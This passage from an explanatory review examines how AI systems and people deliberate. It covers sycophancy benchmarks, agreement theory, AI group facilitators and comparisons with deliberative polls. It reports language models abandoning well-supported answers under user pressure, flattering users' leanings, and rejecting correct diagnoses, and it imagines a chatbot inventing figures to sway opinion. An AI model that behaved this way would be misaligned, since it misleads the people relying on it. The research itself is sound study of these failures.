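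Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns when the simulated user tried them, compared with 20% for fallacious appeals to logic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. It found that appeals to authority worked better than social pressure on the first attempt, but social pressure worked better when the user persisted. A good reason to change an opinion should be about equally persuasive whenever the user mentions it.

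These results overstate the problem for tools like the admissions assistant, whose users typically stopped after two rounds. The simulated user is also always wrong, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.

FIGS comes closer to separating pressure from evidence. Its conversations are shorter, with five messages from a simulated user who wants advice on topics such as work, health and family. With an ordinary prompt, the eight models' sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) across 390 scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. The most common failure was giving up a supported position under pressure. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

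These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because of how Pulipaka and colleagues chose their scenarios. They drafted each one twice, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed on only one version, they kept that version. Some scenarios also tested whether models would revise an opinion when the user produced real evidence, and no model failed these. This is good news but hard to reconcile with GPT-5's refusal to accept correct diagnoses, though a signed confession may be easier to recognise as evidence than a medical argument.

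Telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy from 64% to 7% for Gemini and from 27% to 3% for Astra. It also made them colder. Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings and circumstances in 42% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both warmth and firmness left Gemini with 25% sycophancy and almost no coldness, though the researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules. An admissions assistant could presumably do something similar by acknowledging the officer's point without moving its slider.

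### Does a sycophantic adviser lead to worse decisions?

A model can flatter people and still be useful to them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then made their choice.

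The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the sycophancy to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

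Making the AI more sycophantic still made people's choices converge less, although they ended up no further apart than the choices of people who had no chat. The most likely explanation is that even a flattering answer mentions facts and counterarguments that people had overlooked, and these usually affect their choices more than the flattery does.

This makes sycophancy look less alarming, at least for people who want advice and haven't decided yet. The participants had only stated a leaning and hadn't defended a position over many turns. The accuracy gain is also small, and it could come from participants following a well-informed AI more often rather than judging its arguments better.

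### What rational agreement would look like

One theory of how two parties with different information should revise their opinions begins with a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theorem and then extends it. The theorem concerns two perfect Bayesians, people who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They have seen different things but share a prior, so they would give the same estimate if they had the same information. If their current estimates are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

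An opinion is itself evidence. If the AI says 65% and a perfectly rational officer still says 40%, he must have seen something unfavourable, and the AI should lower its estimate even if he never says what it was. If the AI lowers its estimate only slightly, he learns that its own evidence is strong. In 2005, Scott Aaronson showed that such an exchange leads to approximate agreement fairly quickly, however complicated the subject is.

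Nobody is a perfect Bayesian, and an officer and a regression model don't share a prior. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace both assumptions with a weaker one that they call conversation calibration. The AI and the person take turns to state a number for each case, and learn the true outcome once they agree. Take all the applicants for whom the officer said 40% and the AI then replied 55%. If the AI is conversation-calibrated, 55% of them turn out to be successful. The same has to hold in every round, for every pair of numbers *v* (the AI's reply) and *v*′ (what the officer had just said):

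Σ (*v* − *y*) = 0

The sum covers all cases in that round with that pair of numbers, and *y* is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The officer has to meet the same condition in his own rounds.

The AI should adjust its estimate according to how well the officer's disagreement has predicted outcomes in the past, which is a better rule than the admissions formula. If applicants whom the AI gives a 65% chance of success and the officer gives 40% succeed 65% of the time, his disagreement adds no information and the AI should keep its estimate. If they succeed 30% of the time, the AI should move to 30%, beyond his own estimate. The AI should give weight to how persuasively he argues only if his more persuasive arguments have been right more often.

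If both sides meet the condition, their estimates come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Across all cases where the officer said *v*′ and the AI replied *v*, the outcomes average *v*, so the AI's average squared error is lower than the officer's by (*v* − *v*′)². As long as more than a fraction δ of cases still have a gap larger than ε, each new round reduces the average squared error by more than δε². That error starts at 1 at most and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. By the same argument, the final estimates are more accurate than either side's first one, and longer conversations bring larger gains.

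The guarantee is loose, since it allows up to 1,000 rounds for the two sides to get within 10 points of each other in 90% of cases. In another version, the two sides state only which action they would take, and they agree when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values. These are worst cases, and a real exchange could settle much sooner.

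Collina and colleagues' approach requires no shared prior and no assumption about how cases arise, but it does require a long series of cases, with the true outcome revealed after each one. They also provide an efficient algorithm that makes any existing prediction model conversation-calibrated, to a close approximation, although there is no such algorithm for the officer.

### When two sides agree and learn nothing

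Two sides can agree without combining what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob each hold a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each has to estimate the chance that the bits differ. Neither can work this out from one bit, so both say 50%. They agree at once and both are perfectly calibrated, but neither has learned anything. If they compared bits, they would know the answer for certain.

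In the admissions version, the AI would know an applicant's grades, the officer would know how strictly the applicant's university marks, and neither fact would predict anything without the other. Exchanging predictions as percentages would not help, but one sentence from the officer about the marking would solve the problem. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting people and AIs exchange reasons instead of just numbers.

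Collina and colleagues identify a condition, called weak learning, under which numbers are enough. It compares three sets of prediction rules: those that use only Alice's information, those that use only Bob's, and those that use both. If a rule in the third set beats a constant guess, a rule in at least one of the first two must also beat it, if only slightly. The two bits violate this condition because a rule that uses both is always right, but no rule that uses only one is right more than 50% of the time.

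Both sides must also meet a stricter version of conversation calibration. If you group the cases by the last two numbers exchanged, neither side may have a rule based on its own information that would have predicted better within any group. When all these conditions hold, the conversation reaches predictions at least as accurate as the best rule in the combined set, without either side revealing its data.

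To see why, suppose the final predictions were worse than the best combined rule. Then, in some group of cases with the same final prediction, the combined rule would beat that constant prediction. By the weak-learning condition, Alice or Bob would also have a rule that beats it. But they have already used every such rule, so the final predictions can't be worse than the best combined rule.

The result applies to rules that add up separate contributions, as the admissions regression does. If the officer has read an essay that the AI hasn't, and a good essay simply adds points, exchanging percentages can capture the essay's full value. But the exchange can miss cases where the meaning of one fact depends on another. About a tenth of the arguments in Ma and colleagues' pilot involved this kind of dependence.

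### How far people and models are from this

Real people are far from meeting the calibration condition. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants were confident in many wrong answers. People also tend to change their opinions too little, as most users of the admissions assistant did, and a conversation can't lead two sides to agree for good reasons if one of them barely considers what the other says.

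Language models have the opposite problem of giving up their answers too readily, or have both problems in turn. The models in SPINE got steadily less accurate as the conversation went on, whereas a calibrated model would get more accurate. GPT-4o gave up its diagnosis almost as often when the doctor was wrong as when the doctor was right. A model that reasons for longer before it answers may just become stubborn instead.

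In principle, the AI's half of the problem could be fixed without a better language model. The system would record the officer's estimate, the AI's estimate and the eventual outcome for every applicant, then use those records to set the AI's revised estimate, which the language model would explain. The difficulty is that each officer produces little data. If both sides round to the nearest 10 points, there are 121 possible pairs of estimates, so an officer with 300 files a year supplies two or three cases per pair on average, and many outcomes arrive late or never.

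## Can AI help groups deliberate, including on questions with no correct answer?

Like Alice and Bob, each member of a committee knows something the others don't, and the members can't combine what they know just by comparing conclusions. Psychologists study this problem with the hidden profile task, in which researchers divide the facts about several options among the members of a group. The group can identify the best option only if its members share the facts that each of them alone knows.

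In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave a task of this kind to 138 groups of three strangers, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone saw the ratings for four attributes, including publications and citations. Each member also saw the ratings for two more attributes, such as teaching and mentorship, that the other members couldn't see.

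| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, so a vote would only show them that they disagree. Member 2 has no reason to prefer A until the other two mention A's teaching, mentorship and collaborations.

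Groups usually talk more about facts that everyone has than about facts that only one person has. Córdova and colleagues give three reasons: the details are hard to keep track of, quiet members never mention what they know, and the group settles on an early favourite. They built an AI facilitator to address each problem. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a different candidate.

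### How the facilitator decides when to speak

A facilitator that interrupts too often is a nuisance, so the software has a procedure for staying silent.

1. Every ten seconds, it checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, GPT-5 reads the conversation and scores each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 by how much it would help at that moment. The score for a summary goes up when people discuss several things at once or repeat themselves. The score for a nudge goes up when someone hasn't written anything in the last eight to ten lines, and the score for devil's advocate goes up when everyone agrees quickly without objections. A recent intervention of the same kind lowers the score.
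3. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes the message, in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the facilitator does nothing.
4. Before posting, the software checks the chat again. If someone has written in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.

Córdova and colleagues set the threshold at 70 because their scoring guide described scores of 60 to 70 as a moderate need. They checked the threshold on pilot conversations but did not compare it with others.

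A third of the groups had no AI, a third had an AI that posted its messages to the whole group, and in the other third, each member had an AI whose messages nobody else saw. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. In each of the two AI conditions, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). A rough calculation that combines the AI conditions puts the true improvement between 7 and 41 percentage points.

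The AI did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not have improved the results by recommending A, and the groups had no AI verdict to over-rely on. For the shared version, however, the prompt listed which attributes each member had private information about, so the AI could ask the right person about teaching. The prompt also instructed the AI to summarise the discussion by counting the exceptional ratings that members had mentioned for each candidate, and the complete count gives the answer to this task. A real hiring committee has no such rule and may not know who holds the missing fact.

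### More agreement or better information?

A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, which earned each member a $1.50 bonus. An AI could therefore raise the success rate just by helping groups agree. The first row below shows the number of unanimous groups, calculated from the paper's odds ratios for unanimous votes.

| | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups, out of 46 | 23 | 37 | 38 |
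| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Many more groups voted unanimously with AI, but their unanimous votes were only slightly more likely to be right. Without AI, 65% of unanimous votes were right, and 15 groups succeeded. In each AI condition, 26 groups succeeded, and 24 or 25 would have succeeded if their unanimous votes had also been right 65% of the time. Nearly all of the gain therefore came with greater agreement.

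Still, the AI can't have been pushing groups to agree on a random candidate. The 92 groups with AI produced 29 more unanimous votes, and 22 more correct ones, than they would have at the rates of the groups without AI. If the extra agreement had been random, only about a third of those 29 votes would have gone to A.

The measure may also exaggerate how badly the other groups did, since it counted a 2–1 vote for A as a failure. If many of the 23 divided groups without AI voted 2–1 for A, a majority rule alone would have narrowed the gap.

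Groups with AI shared modestly more information in their chats. Groups without AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for candidate A, compared with 1.9 for groups with a private AI and 2.3 for groups with the shared AI. Only the shared AI's improvement was statistically significant, on a one-tailed test. Facts that everyone already had came up again about half as often in groups with a private AI as in groups without AI, after adjusting for how much they discussed. Members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with AI as without it, even though the nudges were meant to bring in quiet people.

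Córdova and colleagues also worked out how many members of each group had seen enough evidence by the end to prefer A. The table gives the number of groups that voted unanimously for A.

| Members with enough evidence to prefer A | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 | 15 of 33 | 10 of 23 |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 | 11 of 13 | 16 of 23 |

One member favours A from the start, so the first row includes groups that shared very little useful information. A few more groups were well informed with the shared AI than without AI, and fewer were with the private AI. But groups with AI did better in both rows. If they had used their information only as well as the groups without AI did, about 16 would have succeeded with the shared AI and 14 with the private one. Most of the gain must therefore come from how groups used their information rather than from having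 better information.

The summaries may be the reason, because nearly every participant saw one, and a running count makes it easier for someone to give up a favourite. If so, a shared table where members fill in the ratings might work just as well. The experiment can't test this, because every AI group received all three interventions and no group used a simpler tool. It also didn't compare the AI with a human facilitator or with an AI that intervened on a fixed schedule, so it can't show that the scoring procedure was worth using.

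An earlier experiment that included human facilitators had less encouraging results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, another hidden profile task. Each group had no facilitator, a single message asking members to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o increased information sharing by getting the least engaged members more involved, but neither it nor the human facilitators had a significant effect on the final decision. The human facilitators were participants assigned to the role, according to Córdova and colleagues, so trained facilitators might have done better.

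Groups facilitated by GPT-4o shared more information but did not make better decisions. The newer facilitator did improve decisions, with little increase in sharing. Both results suggest that getting facts into the chat isn't enough for a group to decide well. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results conflict. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model and smaller groups (three people instead of about five). Their task may also have been easier, because one member already favoured the right candidate and the other two did not both favour the same wrong one.

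### Devil's advocates and junior members

A group can also be unanimous because someone was afraid to object. One traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option regardless of their own view. But the arguments can seem insincere, and the person making them risks annoying more powerful colleagues. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

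A dissenting AI can make it easier for one person to resist a panel of AI advisers, but a junior employee faces pressure from people who may control their pay. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) recreated this pressure with 48 Koreans in groups of four. They randomly assigned three people in each group to be "seniors" and one to be a "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer an ambitious one. Everyone believed the seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus, but all participants received the same pay.

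Each group made one decision without AI and one with it, about whom to promote or which contractor to hire. When the AI took part, GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument to the majority's view after about every eight messages. Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when they had the AI. Their workload and how safe they felt disagreeing did not change significantly.

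*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, described a more ambitious design before it was tested. The junior member could privately send an objection to the AI, which would rephrase it and present it to the group as the AI's own. The AI would also keep producing its own counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which ones came from the junior member. The designers expected this to make junior members feel safer.

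*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relay had the opposite effect. Half of the 24 groups used the relay, and only the junior member knew it existed.

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
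| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the overall process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors with the relay also reported more mental effort and time pressure than juniors without AI. They had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI, and then wait for its next turn. One complained that the AI made their idea sound too formal.

The interviews suggest why the relay backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who objects in person may at least get an answer, but these juniors watched the group ignore their arguments because they appeared to come from a machine. The seniors might have paid more attention if they had known that some messages came from a colleague, but with only one junior in the group, they could then have easily guessed who disagreed with them.

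These results come from only 12 juniors in each AI condition. The junior ratings for the counterargument condition match to the second decimal in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so both apparently describe the same 12 groups. The 2026 experiment therefore doesn't independently confirm that counterarguments help.

Neither paper can show whether the AI improved decisions, because the tasks had no correct answer. The juniors preferred the ambitious candidate because the researchers gave them reasons to. Across all conditions, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. A junior who feels heard may be more willing to speak up next time, which would be a benefit. But satisfaction can also rise when a group listens to an objection and then makes the same decision it would have made without it.

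### Thinking with an AI before the discussion

Contested questions, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, have no correct answer to score against, so researchers have looked at how well people argue, whether a group's views become less extreme, and whether opinions change the way they do after a carefully organised public discussion.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* measures the quality of argument with the Discourse Quality Index. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans in groups of three discussed live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes talking with Gemma 4, an open language model from Google that took no part in the discussion itself. It asked them to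 explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had talked with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 62% of the AI groups scored above the typical video group. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, so neither extra time nor the questions alone can explain the result. Writing alone did not significantly improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

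The benefit appeared in groups with members on both sides of the issue. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three kinds of preparation led to similar scores. Disagreement may give people a reason to use what they have prepared. However, 88 groups are too few to rule out a small benefit in groups without opposing views.

Gemma 4 also scored the discussions, which could bias the scores, because people who have just spent seven minutes with a model may pick up phrasing that the same model rates highly. The researchers report that its scores agreed well with those of a different Google model and with human checks of 108 messages. This makes a serious bias less likely, but independent human scoring of all the discussions would show whether there is one.

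A better score on this index doesn't show that the reasons were true. One participant argued that searches backed by a warrant after a crime would work as well as scanning everyone in public. That argument would get the same score even if such searches caught half as many criminals as scanning did.

The AI doesn't seem to have pushed people toward particular opinions. After the reflection, 30% of those who had talked with it had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who had written alone and 17% of those who had watched the video. But by the end of the group discussion, opinions had changed by about the same amount and in the same direction in all three conditions, so the AI apparently led people to do some of their reconsidering earlier. Those who had talked with the AI also felt a little more empathy for their opponents before the discussion than those who had written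 alone, and this difference remained afterwards.

### Keeping a group from becoming more extreme

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they often end up with a more extreme version of their original opinion. Psychologists call this group polarisation. One explanation is that the group mostly hears arguments for its own side. Another is that people adjust their opinions to fit in.

*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compares two AIs for group deliberation. A "supportive" AI summarised the discussion and pointed out common ground. A "deliberative" AI looked for a perspective nobody in the group had expressed, using profiles built from a survey of over 12,000 Dutch people about climate policy. It then described to the group the kind of person who holds that view, and argued from that person's point of view using evidence from a prepared set of documents.

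Each group of four discussed two Dutch policies, one with each AI: requiring homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance, and expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. When the AI added missing perspectives, most groups moved away from their initial leaning. When it looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further toward their initial leaning. The largest shift of this kind was in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start.

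The study had 16 students in four groups, so it is closer to a demonstration than a test. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive and note that differences in the groups' starting opinions may have affected the comparison. The study also had no discussion without AI for comparison, so the groups that became more extreme might have done so anyway.

The result raises a problem for facilitators that encourage agreement. In the hiring task, agreement was useful because the members' combined information pointed to one candidate. But when a one-sided group discusses a contested policy, a summary of its common ground contains only one side's arguments. The same intervention could therefore help one group find an answer and make another more certain of an opinion that nobody has challenged.

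A more moderate opinion is not necessarily a better one. If a group mildly favours home insulation and then learns that it saves far more money than they thought, they should favour it more strongly. A measure of polarisation would count that as a failure, and would count it as a success if the group gave up a sound position because of misleading objections.

### Comparing an AI's influence with a public discussion

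A deliberative poll offers a standard that doesn't assume moderation is good. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers is an estimate of how the public's views would change if people had time to consider the matter properly.

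*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence by comparing it with the opinion changes that deliberative polls produce. People who disagree about taxes can't agree on which way a chatbot should move opinions about taxes, but they might agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change minds. If an AI changes opinions in a similar way, its influence is less worrying.

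Researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including voting, climate, taxes and the behaviour of AI chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans talk one-on-one with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed the policies, typically for ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel. Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed policies said the AI had changed their views.

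For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. This was true for the political questions and those about chatbots, but not for people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated some much more highly than others. GPT-5 got some of the lowest ratings but changed opinions about as much as the rest.

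The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. Opinions in general became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, although not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that nobody in a private chat has to listen to a member of the other party.

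This is evidence against one serious worry, that chatbots systematically push the public away from the conclusions it would reach through discussion. It is much weaker evidence of how well anyone reasons. For example, a poll might increase support for a tax because participants learn what the tax would fund. A chatbot could produce the same increase by inventing a figure, and the benchmark would count the two as equivalent.

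Deliberative polls can also be wrong. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and facts change after the poll is over. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration for this reason. They also point out that an AI might sometimes inform people better than the poll did and look worse in the comparison, so they advise against training models to match the polls.

Contested questions usually involve facts that researchers can check, such as how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people or what it costs to insulate a house. Researchers running deliberative polls have tested participants' knowledge and found that it improved. In the experiments with AI, participants only rated their own understanding or reported their opinions. Researchers could have the AI make both true and false factual claims during a discussion, then test which ones people believe. This would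 measure how well people tell true claims from false ones on a contested question, without anyone having to decide which policy is right.

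## When is deliberation worth the extra time, and does it build skill?

A group discussion uses up several people's time, and even a one-to-one discussion with an AI is slow. In the admissions experiment, people took a median of 236 seconds per decision with the deliberative assistant and 33 seconds with static explanations. The extra 203 seconds came with 7.4 more correct decisions per 100, which gives a price for each additional correct decision:

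203 seconds ÷ 0.074 ≈ 2,740 seconds, or about 46 minutes

This figure is rough because it is a difference in median times divided by a difference in mean accuracy, and a few very long conversations could make the average time much higher than the median. The accuracy gain is also uncertain. Each additional correct decision would take 24 extra minutes if the gain were at the top of its plausible range (14 points), and more than five and a half hours if it were at the bottom (1 point).

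The estimate also applies only to hard cases, because Ma and colleagues picked borderline applicants whom people and the AI each judged correctly only about half the time. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the reliance ratios from the experiment would imply an accuracy gain of only about 1.2 percentage points, and each additional correct decision would take nearly five extra hours. People using the assistant spent 213 seconds more per decision than people working alone, and their accuracy gain was not statistically significant.

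Whether deliberation is worth 46 minutes depends on how serious a mistake would be. Ma and colleagues advise against it for repetitive, low-stakes decisions such as content moderation. They think it suits healthcare, investment and criminal justice better, especially complex or borderline cases, but may be unnecessary when the person or the AI is already very good at the task. The admissions officer's decisions matter a lot to applicants, but he has 300 files, and discussing them all would take him 17 hours longer than reading static explanations.

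### Choosing which cases to discuss

He could save much of that time by discussing only some of the files. The software could start a discussion when he and the AI disagree, when the AI is uncertain, or when he has a record of accepting its mistakes.

Disagreement is the easiest of these to detect, as long as he answers first. In the earlier 100-file example, he and the AI disagreed on 44 files, so discussing only those would take about 2.5 extra hours instead of 5.6. He would lose the chance to catch the eight files that both got wrong, but finding them would mean discussing all 56 on which they agreed. The real saving might be smaller, because some of the 203 seconds were spent setting a slider for every attribute. A quick "admit" or "reject" would reveal a disagreement about the verdict, but not one about the reasons.

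Starting a discussion whenever the AI is uncertain could catch some of the mistakes it shares with the officer. If the model gives an applicant a 52% chance, the file is worth another look even if the officer agrees. But this works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If the model is overconfident, many of its mistakes will not lead to a discussion.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests software that decides when to intervene based on how much the user trusts the AI. Its experiments used sequences of 30 problems, with both a well-calibrated AI that was right 71% of the time and an overconfident one that was right 64% of the time. It reports a 20% improvement in decision accuracy from adapting to trust, and less over-reliance when the software inserted pauses at selected moments. A pause gives people time to think but no new information or argument, so the result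 supports choosing the right moment to intervene but provides little evidence about conversation.

### What time pressure changes

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people play doctors treating sick aliens. Each case was a logic puzzle in which participants used the alien's symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine. The best medicine scored 1, a workable but weaker one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and its recommendations scored 0.70 on average.

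In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw timers, including a 60-second countdown for each alien. "Over-reliance" in the table is the share of wrong or weaker recommendations that people followed.

| | Score, no timers | Seconds | Over-reliance | Score, with timers | Seconds | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
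| AI's advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Person answers first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other two groups and over-relied more, but their scores were about the same. Following a weaker recommendation still earned half a point, which helps explain why the extra over-reliance had so little effect on their scores.

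At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 and score about 17. The faster method might therefore help more patients in a crowded emergency room, although it also loses more points to poor prescriptions (about 8 compared with 5). If those mistakes do serious harm, the slower method could still be better.

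Time pressure can make people rely on an AI more or less. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice, then usually relied on it less when given less time to reconsider. The pathologists described earlier also answered first, but they gave the AI more weight under time pressure.

Two other findings suggest drawbacks to selective deliberation. Without timers, people who saw the AI's advice first on only some puzzles over-relied on it more than people who always saw it first. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, and an assistant that intervenes only occasionally might have the same problem. In a smaller experiment with 159 people, those who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly once the timers were gone. An officer who has learned to rush may not slow down just because the software opens a discussion.

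### Adapting help to the person

People also differed in how much they over-relied, and these differences were fairly stable within a session. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how much they over-relied. On hard, timed puzzles, the half that over-relied more scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. This exploratory analysis included only people who got a random mix of help, so each half probably had only about two dozen people.

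In a follow-up, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to identify over-reliers early enough to help them (*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*). They used "probe questions", puzzles on which they deliberately gave people a wrong recommendation. In a first study with 147 people, two probes identified the over-reliers with 92% accuracy, and adding personality questionnaires and response times did not improve the accuracy. The 92% may be optimistic because it comes from the best of four kinds of probe, which only about a quarter of the participants saw.

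In the second study, 526 people answered two probes, and the software then chose how to help them. In the personalised version, people who over-relied on the AI saw its advice first when the AI was certain and got none when it was uncertain. The others nearly always saw the advice first. The table shows how far people scored above or below the AI.

| Help after the probes | Everyone | Over-reliers | Others |
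|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +4 points | +3 | +5 |
| Advice always first | +4 | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | 0 | −10 | +9 |

Personalised help significantly improved the over-reliers' scores. For the others, the differences in score were not significant, but personalised help made them slower than always seeing the advice first (51 seconds per puzzle compared with 44). Across all participants, it brought no significant improvement.

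Even the over-reliers' gain is weak evidence of better judgement. The researchers defined the AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, so after the probes, the software hid every wrong recommendation from people it had classified as over-reliers. It filtered out the bad advice for them, using information that no real system has. With a realistic estimate of uncertainty, some wrong recommendations would get through and some correct ones would be hidden.

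Personalisation also seems to have changed habits among the more careful users. They followed 41% of wrong recommendations when help was personalised and 18% when they saw a random mix of help. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who saw varied help for longer learned to check the AI's answer, while those who switched early to personalised help developed a wider range of strategies, including accepting the advice or ignoring it.

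These experiments compared ways of giving or withholding a recommendation. None tested a conversation, so they support selective deliberation only by analogy. An admissions office would have to be careful with probes, because a deliberately wrong recommendation could lead it to unfairly reject a real applicant. It could run the probes on old files instead.

### Testing people without the AI

Spending 46 extra minutes per additional correct decision would be easier to justify if the discussion also taught the officer something. Suppose he discusses 50 hard files, which takes 2.8 extra hours and produces about four additional correct decisions. If he then became 5 percentage points more accurate on the next 250 files without any further discussion, he would get another 12 or 13 right, and the extra time per additional correct decision would fall to about 10 minutes. To find out whether people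 learn this way, researchers have to test them on new cases without the AI.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built such tests into their experiments in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For example, Daniel wants to become more flexible and lose weight, so a set with pilates suits him better than one with running. On each question, participants could get no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or the option to request both.

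The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help at random, with unaided test questions before, between and after two rounds of practice. Software then used the data to learn which kind of help to offer to whom. It took account of the concept behind the question, what the person already knew, and whether they enjoyed effortful thinking. It aimed to maximise a reward with two parts:

reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without AI

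The software optimises only for the current answer when λ is 0 and only for learning when λ is 1. Learning is harder to optimise because its result comes later, so the software scores each kind of help by the person's later test answer on the same concept.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the resulting versions on 316 people and then on 964. Help chosen for accuracy reliably improved accuracy while the AI was present, and produced complementary performance. As in the alien experiment, though, the software had information about when the AI was wrong. In the smaller experiment, help chosen for learning improved unaided answers significantly more than help chosen for accuracy, but only among people less inclined to effortful thinking. The larger experiment did not reproduce that result, so the evidence that the method teaches people anything extra is weak.

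Buçinca and colleagues blame a weak signal and the lack of any kind of help that reliably improves learning. Each unaided test in the software's training data had only three questions. The explanations may not have taught much either. "Pilates supports flexibility goals" gives a reason for pilates but doesn't correct someone who chose running because they thought weight loss mattered more. A contrastive explanation would compare the two choices and address that misconception.

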